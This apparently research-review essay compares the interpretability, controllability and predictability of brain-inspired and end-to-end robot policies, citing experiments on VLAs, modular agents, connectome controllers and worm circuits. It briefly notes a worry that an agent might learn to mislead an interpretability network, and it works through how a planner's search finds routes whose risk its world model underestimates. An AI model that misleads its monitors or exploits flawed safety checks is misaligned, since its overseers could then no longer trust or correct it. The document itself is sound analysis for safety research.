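# Whether brain-inspired embodied agents are easier to interpret and control than end-to-end learned policies

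## What is being compared, and what would count as easier

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body, which may be physical, like a robot arm, or simulated. The agent's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into movement. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, with a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs serve the task.

In *Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare two broad ways to build embodied agents. An end-to-end learned policy is trained as a single system that turns sensor input into action, and no designer fixes the steps in between. A modular agent has parts with stated jobs, such as perception, decision-making and action, and each part passes defined signals to the next.

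Some researchers hold that agents modeled on the brain are easier to interpret and control than end-to-end learned policies. Neuroscientists can name functions for many brain regions, so the functions of the matching parts in a robot would seem to be known in advance. To test this claim, researchers must first define "brain-inspired", which covers several quite different practices, and "easier", which covers several different properties.

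### One control cycle of each kind

The main end-to-end policies in current robotics are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires camera images and a natural-language instruction as input and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only selects from ready-made skills. The paper traces VLAs back to CLIPort, which learned which object to move and where to put it, followed by Google's RT-1, whose training data covered 700 tasks and 130,000 recorded episodes. RT-2 and OpenVLA then took models that already handled images and text and adapted them to robot data.

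*MANGO* (2026), a work on automated testing of VLAs, describes the cycle formally. At step t, the model receives an image from each camera, the instruction, and readings of the robot's own posture. It returns a chunk of h actions, a_t to a_{t+h−1}, for the robot to carry out in order. Zhang and Deng (2026) report in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that one pass through the network typically takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, and that a chunk typically covers half a second to two seconds of movement at 10 to 50 targets a second. Each target is nearly always a joint or gripper position. A conventional low-level feedback controller, running up to a thousand times a second, converts the difference between the target and actual positions into motor torque. While the robot carries out a chunk, the network does not respond to anything new. If someone bumps the arm, only the low-level controller responds, and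 it pushes back towards the commanded position whether or not that is sensible.

"End-to-end" is a matter of degree. The learned part outputs a position target, which hand-tuned control then carries out. Kawaharazuka and colleagues also describe recent VLAs such as π0.5 and GR00T N1 as hierarchical, with one stage for language and planning and another for motion. These models still count as end-to-end because training, rather than an engineer, determines what most of the numbers passed between the stages represent.

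One modular agent is OK-Robot, which Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) built from existing components to pick up objects in homes and drop them elsewhere. Before any task, a person films the room with a phone that records depth as well as colour. A detection network finds objects in each frame, and the agent stores them in a map of 5-centimetre cubes. Each occupied cube carries a vector (a list of numbers) from CLIP, a network that gives matching pictures and phrases similar vectors. When someone requests an object, the agent turns the phrase into a vector and selects the cube whose vector has the largest dot product with it. A path planner brings the robot within arm's reach of that spot. The head camera then takes a new picture, a grasping network proposes grips, and a segmentation network uses the words of the request to outline the object. The agent discards every grip outside the outline,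 favours a flat, horizontal one among the rest, closes the gripper and lifts. The steps run in a fixed order, with no check for errors between them.

A person can inspect what passes between the steps of that chain: a phrase, a place on a map, an outline, a grip. But each step contains a neural network that is no easier to interpret than a VLA. More recent modular agents also make the sequence of steps less fixed. In *MAESTRO* (2025), a vision-language model decides which perception and control tools to call, which moves some of the decisions back inside a large network.

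### Four senses of "brain-inspired"

In the most literal sense, a brain-inspired agent copies a brain's wiring. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the connectome of an adult fly, the map of its neurons and the synapses between them, as the controller of a simulated fly. The strength of each connection is the number of excitatory synapses minus the number of inhibitory ones, and it stays fixed during training. In each cycle, an encoder compresses the sensor readings and feeds them to the sensory neurons. Activity then spreads along the copied connections, every neuron updates its state, and a decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for walking. The encoder, the decoder and the update rule are all learned, first by imitating an ordinary network that could already control walking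 and then by trial and error. The agent is therefore brain-inspired, and everything except its wiring is trained end to end.

A second sense is copying the brain's division of labour among regions, but not its wiring. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Brain*, start from the hippocampus as a store of spatial maps, the prefrontal cortex as a planner and the cerebellum as a corrector of movement, and propose an agent with separate modules for sensing, function, memory and hardware. Zhang and Deng propose, as one of their hypotheses to test, a cerebellum-like module that runs alongside the policy and predicts the result of each command. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroVLA*, have built a system of this kind, with a "cortical" planner, a "cerebellar" module that smooths movement and a "spinal" controller for fast reactions.

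Designers can also keep an ordinary architecture and add brain-like constraints to its training. In a brain, long connections take up space and use energy. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, imposed a similar constraint on small policy networks by giving every artificial neuron a position on a plane and penalizing each connection by roughly log(d|w| + 1), where d is the connection's length and w its weight. As they increased the penalty, the networks separated into clusters that each handled movement along one axis, though the researchers had not specified this division. Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as biological neurons do, loosely belong in the same category, since the constraint applies to how units signal and doesn't specify what any of them is for.

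In the last sense, an agent is brain-inspired if its design is based on a theory of what the brain is doing, such as active inference. According to that theory, an agent acts to keep its sensations close to its predictions.

None of the four guarantees modules, and modules need no neuroscience. The table gives one example for each combination.

| | Parts with stated jobs | No parts with stated jobs |
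|---|---|---|
| **Takes something from neuroscience** | NeuroVLA: planner, cerebellar module, spinal controller | The plain spiking network that Jin and colleagues trained as a comparison |
| **Takes nothing from neuroscience** | OK-Robot: map, path planner, grasping network | OpenVLA: one adapted vision-language model |

The spiking network in the upper right cell is an ordinary network with spiking units swapped in. It has no interpretable parts, and it also failed to learn a usable gait. Other groups have had more success with similar networks. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) addresses the difficulty of training spiking controllers end to end, and *SpikingNav* (2026) puts a spiking policy into a standard learning pipeline for indoor navigation. *SpikingNav* reports gains in efficiency and robustness to corrupted images, but neither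 affects whether anyone can understand how the policy works.

Neither a system's row nor its column shows how interpretable it is. Soligo and colleagues' networks had no designed parts, but interpretable parts emerged in them. OK-Robot's modules are hard to inspect internally, although what passes between them is easy to inspect. NeuroVLA's parts have anatomical names, but Guo and colleagues argue for it on the basis of performance, not interpretability. They report that it reduced jerk in the commanded motion by 75.6% and recovered from 54.8% of collisions, while the VLAs they compared it with recovered from none. A name like "cerebellar module" describes what the designer intended, and it takes an experiment to show whether the trained module does that job and no other.

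### Three measures

Interpretability is how well a person can correctly identify what inside the agent produced its behaviour. A neat explanation of a network is easy to produce and may be false, so a fair measure tests each explanation. Someone names an internal cause for a piece of behaviour, then someone alters that cause and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. The score is the share of explanations that pass. In practice hardly anyone keeps such a score, and Soligo and colleagues remark that the field has no formal metrics for interpretability.

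Controllability is how reliably a deliberate change to a goal, a limit or an internal signal has the intended effect and no other. Measuring it requires two numbers, one for how much the intended behaviour changed and one for how much everything else did. Soligo and colleagues come close to reporting both. In a small three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, they disabled one cluster of a trained network by setting all its parameters to a large negative value, which cut forward and backward moves by 83%. The agent succeeded less often, as expected when it could barely move along one axis, but the proportion of its actions that failed did not rise. The separation was less clean in a network trained with a weaker wiring penalty, where disabling one cluster cut vertical moves by 91% and disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%.

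Predictability is how accurately someone can forecast an agent's behaviour in new situations. The natural measure is forecast error. A tester shows a person several unfamiliar situations, records a prediction for each, runs the agent, and calculates the share of predictions that were wrong. For continuous movement, the tester instead averages the distance between the predicted and actual paths. The closest established concept is what Zachary Lipton called simulatability, which Soligo and colleagues describe as how easily a person can predict a model's output from its input and an explanation. A proper test would also include forecasters who have watched the agent but never seen the explanation, to check whether the explanation improves predictions.

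To look inside a network, researchers often train a probe, a simple model that reads one chosen fact, such as the colour of the requested object, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present in a form that a simple model can extract, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test for use with an intervention, in which they change an internal signal and observe what the agent does. The result depends on the kind of change. When Soligo and colleagues disabled a cluster of parameters in the three-dimensional task, the agent mostly stopped moving along one axis and average return fell by 36%. When they instead reversed the sign of those parameters, the agent moved the wrong way along that axis and average return fell by 73%.

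A sparse autoencoder is useful when researchers don't know in advance which facts to look for. Single neurons in a large network seldom mean anything on their own. The sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to convert the first one's activity into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Researchers then name each feature after what the situations that activate it have in common. The name is a guess until an intervention on the feature confirms it.

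### A robot brings the wrong cup

Suppose someone asks a robot for the red cup and it comes back with a blue one.

If the robot works like OK-Robot, an engineer would check its steps in order, starting with the two that use the words "red cup". The agent uses them first to query its map and again to outline the object before grasping. The engineer would check whether the query returned the place where the red cup stood and, if so, whether the outline fell on the cup or on its neighbour. Liu, Orru and colleagues sorted their own failures in much this way after 171 attempts in ten homes. The most common single cause was retrieving the wrong object from the map (9.3%), followed by awkward grips (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%). Small changes of wording could determine whether a query worked. For example, "grey eye glass box" failed where "grey eyeglass box" worked. If the cup fault is of this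 sort, rewording the query may fix it within a minute.

This search could miss a good deal. It can show that the map returned the blue cup for the words "red cup", but not why, because the reason lies inside CLIP. The map is also static, so if someone has swapped the two cups since the scan, every log entry before the grasp will look right. Two cups that touch may share a cube, whose vector then blends both. The request itself may have been ambiguous, and *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), which presents a modular agent that users correct in ordinary language, treats underspecified instructions as a frequent cause of failure. Some faults arise only when parts interact. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that robot skills that work individually can fail when one has to start from the state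 in which another finished. Errors compound even without such interactions. If three independent modules each work 80% of the time, all three will work only 51% of the time.

A VLA has no such chain to trace, so the natural first test is to hold the scene fixed and change only the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Encoded but Not in Control* on two VLAs and two related models that also learn from predicting video. In scenes where training had always paired the layout with one target, they asked for another object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the target from training in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the better of the two VLAs picked up the requested object 5.8% of the time. On this evidence, a likely explanation for the blue cup is that the robot had always fetched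 a blue cup from that table in training.

Probing a network's internal representations can mislead an investigator. Probes on the two VLAs identified the newly requested target with almost perfect accuracy, so someone relying on a probe alone would find "red cup" clearly represented and might rule out the instruction as a cause of the failure. Yet this representation had little effect on what the arm did. By one attention-based measure, the instruction contributed 9.7% of the input to action generation in the VLA π0.5 on the real robot, and images and the robot's own state contributed the rest. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence still cut π0.5's success on the same simulated object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the instruction affected performance even though it did not select the object.

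Jiang, Cao and colleagues say that they have not established the causal mechanism. An investigator could record the network's activity in a run where the robot does take the red cup, copy part of that activity into the failing run, and see whether the arm changes course. If it does, the copied activity includes a signal that affects the robot's action. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the action by another route, and the copied activity may put the network in a state that it never enters by itself. Fixing the failure would also take longer than changing a phrase, since it would probably require further training on scenes where different instructions call for different objects.

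Two of the three measures gave different results in the same experiment. Someone who ignored the instruction and guessed the scene's usual object would have correctly predicted the robot's choice in at least 86% of the simulated trials. The policies in that setting were therefore quite predictable but close to uncontrollable, at least by the means their users would ordinarily use.

### What each kind of evidence can show

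Much of the writing on this question is argument. In a table, Jiang, Chen and colleagues rate the interpretability of modular architectures "High" and that of end-to-end architectures "Low", with a short reason for each but no measurement. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* calls VLAs "inherently uninterpretable", which, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with probes that read the requested object almost without error. Arguments can explain why a difference should exist and where to look for it, but measurements are needed to determine how large it is and whether training has undone it.

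Jin and colleagues show that a fly's wiring can steer a simulated fly. In their plots, neurons of the same class respond alike, which did not happen when they used a random graph. They base their case for better interpretability on these plots. To test whether the pattern explains the gait, someone would have to silence a class of neurons and check whether the gait changes as the plots suggest.

Controlled experiments change one thing and keep the rest fixed, so researchers can use them to identify causes. When Jin and colleagues shuffled the fly's connections while preserving the number at each neuron, heading error in the sharpest turns rose from 8.29 to 13.55 degrees, which is decent evidence that the particular wiring helps performance. Navigation trials that test modular and end-to-end robots in the same homes are less tightly controlled, since the two designs differ in more than one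 respect. Controlled experiments are also usually small. The policies that Soligo and colleagues analyzed had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and moved through grids of at most 18 cells, and we don't know whether such clean clusters would form in a network the size of a VLA.

Unlike experimental systems, deployed systems, especially self-driving cars, have operated for years among people and events that no designer chose. But their performance is hard to attribute to any one cause. Two companies' vehicles differ in sensors, training data, maps and budgets as well as in architecture, and the companies largely decide which failures outsiders can examine.

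## Arguments from design for and against

Much of the case for brain-inspired agents comes from researchers who have not built the agents they describe. They argue that if engineers decide beforehand what each part is for, nobody has to work it out afterwards. How well this argument holds depends on which part of the agent someone is trying to interpret and how much of that part is learned in training.

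### Modules with clear interfaces

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) assesses eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to build cognitive architectures, which are software implementations of formal theories about how an intelligent system stores and updates knowledge and decides what to do. These architectures consist of distinct modules with clear interfaces, so "we can inspect and verify each component independently". Candidate modules from psychology include perception, working memory, attention and mental simulation. Researchers could study or modify one module without changing the others, and could add monitors or safety limits where information passes between modules.

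Verifying each module is worthwhile, but failed handoffs between robot skills suggest that this does not verify the whole system. Even if a module passes every test, other modules may send it inputs that the testers did not anticipate.

Mineault and colleagues say that experts have built most existing cognitive architectures by hand, over many years, and that each explains only a small set of psychological findings. Attempts to write down human-like assumptions about objects and people have not got far beyond small demonstrations. They propose learning both modules and assumptions from data, using three foundation models (large networks trained on broad data for many uses). The first predicts how people behave across many tasks. The second takes a task and some behaviour and writes the source code of a probabilistic program, which includes chance steps and which researchers can run forwards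 to generate behaviour or backwards to explain it. Running such programs backwards exactly is usually too slow, so the third model learns to approximate the answer.

A person could read the program, but the network that wrote it and the network that approximates its results would be as opaque as any other. If the approximation is poor, the agent will depart from the program, and predictions based on the program will be wrong. Mineault and colleagues list the cost of data, the cost of computing and the difficulty of building the programming languages as the obstacles to this plan. They do not discuss whether trained modules would stick to their assigned jobs, and experiments show that designers cannot assume they will.

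Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, start from predictive coding, a theory in which higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones, which send back the errors. They propose adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory to today's large models. To add actions, they give the agent a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a separate policy network, which picks the action. The policy network sends the world model a copy of each command so that the agent can compare the predicted state with the actual one.

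The compositional part stacks such pairs of networks. A state vector at a high level generates the prediction function for the level below, and an action vector at the high level generates the lower level's policy. That policy runs until it reaches its sub-goal, runs out of time or meets an error it cannot resolve, and control then returns to the higher level. The paper's example is a trip to buy ripe avocados, which breaks down into walking to the door, getting to the car, driving to the shop and so on. Episodic memory, modelled on the hippocampus, would store selected past events, perhaps those the agent predicted badly, which the agent could replay later as training material.

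Rao and colleagues argue that this design is interpretable, but they do not measure interpretability. They support separating the world model from the policy with evidence that the world model then transfers better to new tasks, which is a gain in performance. The design would be more readable than a single large network if a person could read the top level's current sub-goal. Sub-goals such as "walk to the door" would give them a fair idea of the next minute's behaviour. However, nothing in the design makes a learned vector mean "walk to the door". Training favours whatever division of the task produces good behaviour, and the resulting sub-goals may not match any that people have words for.

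Engineers can therefore know where an interface is without knowing what its signals mean. OK-Robot passes a grip to its controller as positions that an engineer defined, so anyone can check the numbers against the object. In Rao's hierarchy, an engineer knows exactly where to find the signal that one level uses to set up the level below, but still has to work out what it represents.

Kralisch and several collaborators address this gap by proposing what they call inherently interpretable architectures. They want specific functions in specific modules, but also "direct access", meaning that the agent should compute in a form people can read, such as a graph, without a second network to translate. They worry that an agent might learn to mislead such a network. They admit that the full list of features may be infeasible in practice, and that an agent confined to human language might be too inflexible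 to perform well.

Kralisch also recommends that researchers start with an architecture small enough to understand completely, enlarge it slightly, and predict before training what it will learn from a given environment and how fast. If the prediction is wrong, they would return to the theory before enlarging the architecture again. This tests whether the design is predictable, which few of these proposals do. However, Kralisch expects a significant and perhaps major share of the predictive success to come from understanding the training data, and the rest from the architecture. If so, people could get much of the same benefit with an end-to-end policy by studying its training data. The cup experiments also suggest this, since the pairings in the training data were enough to predict most of the simulated choices.

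### Agents that behave like people

The same roadmap contains a quite different argument that does not need modules. It concerns embodied digital twins, which are simulations of a brain and body that learn by imitation. Researchers would train a network on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, give it a virtual body in a virtual world, and train it further there. Mineault and colleagues hope that an accurate twin of a human would explore as safely as humans do and generalise from experience as they do.

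Mineault and colleagues start from an argument by Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that simulating human brains in detail would be a safer route to highly capable AI than the alternatives. He reasoned that people should be able to reason about a simulated person because they have long practice at anticipating real ones. The simulation should also share human values, and the work would need such heavy investment in scanning and recording that others could anticipate it. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in each point. A simulation running much faster than a person may be hard to reason about, human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and cruder simulations might speed up the work on detailed ones. They respond that a simulation need only be safer than the other options.

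This argument concerns predictability and offers little on interpretability. The roadmap describes the networks that would predict brain activity as "black box models, like transformers". Such a twin is itself an end-to-end learned system, and differs from a VLA mainly in what it was trained to imitate.

Brain simulations may also be predictable only over short periods. One strict definition of a successful simulation, which the roadmap takes from Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, is that someone who knows the state of brain and body at time T₀ can predict the state x(t) at every later time to within some error ε. Mineault and colleagues doubt that this is a fair standard over long periods, because nervous systems seem to operate near the edge of chaos, where tiny differences grow. They compare the problem to weather forecasting, since meteorologists can predict tomorrow's weather and the general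 climate but not the weather on a given day next year. They suggest judging long-run behaviour by an "embodied Turing test", in which an observer tries to tell the virtual animal from the real one. Passing this test would show that a virtual beaver does the sorts of things beavers do, but it wouldn't help someone standing next to a robot predict its actions beyond the short term.

The roadmap says openly that the safety case rests on "assumptions that are difficult to evaluate". It names four:

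- that brain data constrain a model more tightly than behaviour alone;
- that having a body and acting in the world constrain it more than having neither;
- that wiring maps, and the limit on how much wiring a genome can specify, constrain it more than current architectures do;
- that causal models remain valid over a wider range of situations than conventional ones.

The argument assumes that only a small fraction of possible intelligent systems behave safely and that each added constraint moves the result towards that fraction, though nobody has measured how far. Even if embodiment is one such constraint, it does not favor brain-inspired agents over end-to-end robot policies, because a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a robot has a body too.

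### A planner with guardrails

In *World Models*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) instead places the readable part in the agent's objectives. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted them with language models, which he said depend on fine-tuning, or further training, for their safety. AMI Labs, which he has since co-founded, lists controllable and safe systems among its aims and robotics among its intended uses.

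LeCun distinguishes agents that map a state directly to an action from agents that plan. A VLA belongs with the former. His planner first turns its sensor readings into a representation of the current state, s₀. It then considers a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model f predicts the state that would follow the first action, s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), takes that prediction as the starting point for the next action, and continues to the end of the sequence. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalize predicted states that break a safety rule. The planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total:

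total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs along the way

Long tasks need several levels of planning. In LeCun's example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris, a high-level planner works in coarse steps and sets the sub-goal of reaching the airport, and a lower-level planner works out how to get down to the street and into a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. LeCun bases the scheme on how people and animals plan with mental models of the world, and his long-term goal is an "integrated, modular, cognitive architecture".

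Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room where someone is standing. Route A is short but passes close to the person, with a task cost of 4 and a true contact probability of 0.3. Route B goes around them, with a task cost of 6 and no risk of contact. The guardrail cost is 10 times the predicted probability of contact.

| | Task cost | Predicted contact | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
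| Route A, predicted correctly | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Route A, risk underestimated | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Route B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A guardrail that penalizes risky actions depends on the world model predicting risk accurately. Suppose action A would endanger a person and action B is safer. If the world model predicts A's risk correctly, the robot takes B. If it wrongly puts the risk at 0.1, the robot takes A, which is still just as dangerous to the person, even though the penalty is the same and the search works correctly in both cases.

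The robot switches to the longer route at a predicted contact probability of 0.2, where 4 + 10p = 6. An engineer can make it tolerate some prediction error by raising the penalty. Raising it from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold to 0.02, so a prediction of 0.1 gives A a total of 14 and the robot takes the longer route. But it will also take that route to avoid a real risk of 3%, and if it predicts no chance of contact, raising the penalty has no effect.

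Searching over many options makes underestimates more dangerous. Imagine twenty routes like A, each with a true risk of 0.3, and a world model that is right about each of them 95% of the time and otherwise says 0.1. The chance that it underestimates at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since an underestimated route totals 5 and beats everything else, the robot will take a dangerous route in nearly two searches out of three. A model that is wrong about one route in twenty produces a planner that is wrong most of the time, because the planner looks for low totals and errors are where it finds them. (The calculation assumes that errors on different routes are independent. If they tend to occur together, the figure is lower.)

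Designers could add a check outside the planner, as Waymo does with the validation layer in its self-driving cars, but the check helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the world model.

LeCun wants the world model to predict in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, rather than act as a simulator or video generator. This probably improves its predictions, but it creates a further difficulty because there is no predicted picture for a person to look at. Another component, most likely also trained and in effect a probe, must still convert the abstract vector into a probability of contact. The search would then favour plans that this component wrongly scores as safe, along with plans that the world model gets wrong.

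The design still has advantages. If the engineer halves the penalty to 5, route A totals 5.5 and the robot will take it. The engineer can work this out on paper and doesn't have to retrain anything. The VLAs in the cup experiments offered no such control. The engineer can also use the log to locate faults. If it shows predictions of 0.1 but the robot makes contact on 30% of its trips, the prediction is at fault, not the penalty, although the log won't show why the prediction was wrong.

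The abstract of V-JEPA 2, reprinted by Language Log, describes a world model pre-trained on more than a million hours of video and then trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model let robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects to match a goal image, with no training data from those laboratories' robots. This is decent support for planning with a learned world model, but it doesn't test guardrails, because a goal image specifies only the task objective. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop whose participants included LeCun, still lists how to design certifiably safe robots as an open question.

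### A learned part and an innate part

In LeCun's design, people write the cost functions and the agent learns the world model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes a similar split in the brain. On his account, the cortex learns from scratch, starting with a learning algorithm and no useful content and acquiring that content over a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem do the steering, and they contain evolved reflexes and drives that amount to a reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In his view, all human desires, including the wish for justice, derive from this function directly or indirectly.

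Byrnes is writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do whatever human minds can, but the split between a written reward function and a learned world model also applies to simpler agents. Programmers would write the reward function, so they could read it. However, they could not tell from it what goals the agent had learned, because those goals would be defined in terms of unlabeled concepts in the agent's world model.

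Byrnes gives four reasons not to count on interpreting that world model. Some of its contents may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of habits that make a salesman charming. Even if a researcher can decipher one entry with enough care, there will be millions. The agent keeps learning as it runs, so the analysis goes out of date. And a developer who keeps pausing the agent to repeat the analysis will lose to a competitor who doesn't. Byrnes takes no position on whether a brain-like system's world model would be easier to understand than the inside of a large language model, as people sometimes argue. He considers the comparison irrelevant because all four problems would remain even if it were.

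He is right about that if the question is whether interpretability will make such a system safe. But someone choosing between two robots needs to know which is easier to interpret, and Byrnes leaves that open. His reasons also don't apply equally to all present-day robots. The third reason, and so most of the fourth, doesn't apply to a robot whose weights stay fixed after training, whether or not it is brain-inspired. A robot that only fetches things has a smaller world model than a person. However, advocates of brain-inspired agents usually want continual learning, and Rao's proposal to keep updating the model from replayed memories would bring the third problem back.

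Learning from scratch also affects whether an engineer can predict what a module will do from the function of the matching brain region. If Byrnes is right, the engineer can work out from anatomy how a cortex-like module learns and what it connects to, but not what it will contain. Many disagree with him, including, by his account, most evolutionary psychologists and the school of cognitive science that models thought as probabilistic programs. The cognitive architectures in the roadmap draw on that school and rely on innate knowledge of objects and people. If the mind does have such innate knowledge, a designer who could identify it would know some of a module's contents in advance. But the roadmap plans to learn this knowledge from human data, which would make much of it hard for the designer to identify again.

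In 2022, a small group called aintelope started a project with volunteers to try Byrnes's ideas in simulation. The group planned to give agents in a toy world a few simple instincts and see how these guide what the agents learn. It hoped, among other things, for learning that is both reliable and understandable. By early 2024 it had built a simulated savanna, worked on agents with more than one instinct, mapped where the agents found reward, and received a Foresight Institute grant for two of its members. Its account of that period covers hackathons, software and plans, but includes no measurements of how well anyone could explain or predict the agents. At that stage, the project was evidence that people can build such agents on a small budget, but it had not established whether the instincts make them easier to understand.

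### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

A more pointed objection comes from neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the field's methods of analysis lead to correct explanations. Researchers can't check this on a brain, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording therefore applied the methods to a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level and on which any experiment was possible.

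Researchers applied neuroscience methods to an emulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and of an Atari games console. They disabled components to see what stopped working (lesions) and plotted how a component's activity varied with some quantity (tuning curves). They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another, and dimensionality reduction, which summarizes many signals with a few. According to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), the results looked strikingly like those neuroscientists get from brains, but none of the methods showed how the chip works.

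*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, illustrates a weakness of lesion studies. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in various places. She picks out the few that no longer display video properly, finds that the damage overlaps on the video card, and concludes that a computer needs its video card for video. Her conclusion is correct, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture. Similarly, disabling a cluster in the small policy networks that Soligo and colleagues studied didn't explain how it computed the movements that depended on it. Lesions can still be enough for someone who only wants to stop a robot from moving along one axis, since that person needs to know only which cluster to switch off and what else will stop with it.

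A microprocessor is highly modular, with separate units that engineers designed for arithmetic, storage and decoding instructions. The analyses still did not succeed, which suggests that modules alone do not make a system easy to interpret.

One reply is that engineers, unlike neuroscientists, have the design of the system they are studying. A technician with a faulty 6502 processor would look at the circuit diagram instead of using Granger causality. I think this reply is sufficient for parts that people wrote, such as OK-Robot's path planner or the cost terms in LeCun's planner.

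Knowing the design helps much less with parts that learn. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A diagram of CLIP would not show OK-Robot's builders why a phrase matched the wrong cup. The same is true of the cerebellar module in NeuroVLA, LeCun's world model and nearly everything in Rao's hierarchy. Engineers can record and alter every unit in such a part, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain, but Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip and their analyses still did not explain how it processed information.

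The engineer still knows what each module is supposed to output. If a module is trained to estimate distances in metres, the engineer can check its estimates with a tape measure, even if nobody knows how the module works inside. This makes faults considerably easier to trace. The advantage shrinks when the designer trains all the modules together and only the final behaviour has a right answer, because there may then be nothing outside the agent to compare a module's output with.

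Explanations of how a learned part works are harder to check. Jonas and Kording could compare every finding with the known workings of the chip. Researchers who study trained networks, including those inside a modular robot, have no such reference. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how hard it is to tell an accurate explanation from one that people have imposed on the network when there are no accepted metrics.

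Engineers who copy a nervous system directly depend on neuroscience to explain what its parts do. Jin and colleagues can list every connection in the wiring they took from the fly, but because that wiring evolved, it came with no documentation of what each group of neurons is for. Neuroscientists are still trying to work this out for much of the fly's brain.

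## Small controllers copied from animal nervous systems

Neuroscientists have documented the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* far better than the fly's. It has 302 neurons and about 8,000 synapses, and researchers have mapped its wiring completely and worked out what many of its circuits do. An engineer who borrows one of these circuits starts with a diagram and a description of each neuron's job in the worm. A circuit of ten or twenty neurons is also small enough for one person to watch every unit at once. If copying an animal makes a controller easier to interpret, the effect should appear in controllers built from these circuits.

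### A reflex circuit that parks a rover

When someone taps a worm's dish, the worm moves forwards or backwards. The circuit behind this tap-withdrawal reflex has touch sensors near the front and back of the body, a layer of neurons between sensing and movement, and two competing command neurons, AVA and AVB. If AVB dominates, the worm escapes forwards, and if AVA dominates, it reverses. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) kept this wiring and retrained its connection strengths to control machines. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) extended the work to harder tasks.

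Each simulated neuron has a voltage V, which follows a standard equation from biophysics:

C dV/dt = G (V_rest − V) + sum over synapses of w g (E − V)

The first term pulls the voltage back to its resting level. Each chemical synapse opens by an amount g, between 0 and 1, that rises with the voltage of the sending neuron, and it pulls V towards E. E is 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse and −90 millivolts for an inhibitory one. The circuit also has electrical synapses, which draw two voltages together. A sensor reading sets the voltage of a sensory neuron between −70 and −20 millivolts, and the voltages of the motor neurons are converted back into commands in the same way. Training is a random search that makes small random changes to the parameters and keeps them if the robot does better.

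The circuit used to park the rover had 11 neurons and 28 synapses. It received a start signal and the robot's estimated position and heading, and it set the robot's forward speed and rate of turn. Hasani and colleagues trained the circuit in simulation on a path that went forward, left, forward, right and forward, then stopped. They placed checkpoints along the path, each with a deadline, and penalized the rover's distance from each checkpoint at its deadline. They then moved the trained circuit to a real robot, a Pioneer AT-3. They call its parking "reasonable" and support this with a video.

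They also proposed a way to calculate what each neuron contributes to an action. For the neuron AVA and the motor neuron that turns the rover right, the method plots one point per time step, with AVA's activity on one axis and the motor neuron's on the other. It then converts the slope of the line between each point and the next into an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The angle is positive if both activities rise or both fall, and negative if one rises while the other falls. If AVA goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.6 while the motor neuron goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.7, the angles are 45, 45 and −45 degrees. Most of them are positive, so AVA counts as a positive contributor.

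By this method, AVA and two other neurons contributed positively to right turns, three contributed negatively, and two, including AVB, switched between the two. The published rule can't be exactly the one used to sort neurons into these groups. It counts a contribution as positive if there are more than half as many positive angles as negative ones, and as negative if the reverse holds. With equal numbers, both conditions are true, and no neuron with any nonzero angles could fall into the switching group. Presumably the actual rule required a clear majority.

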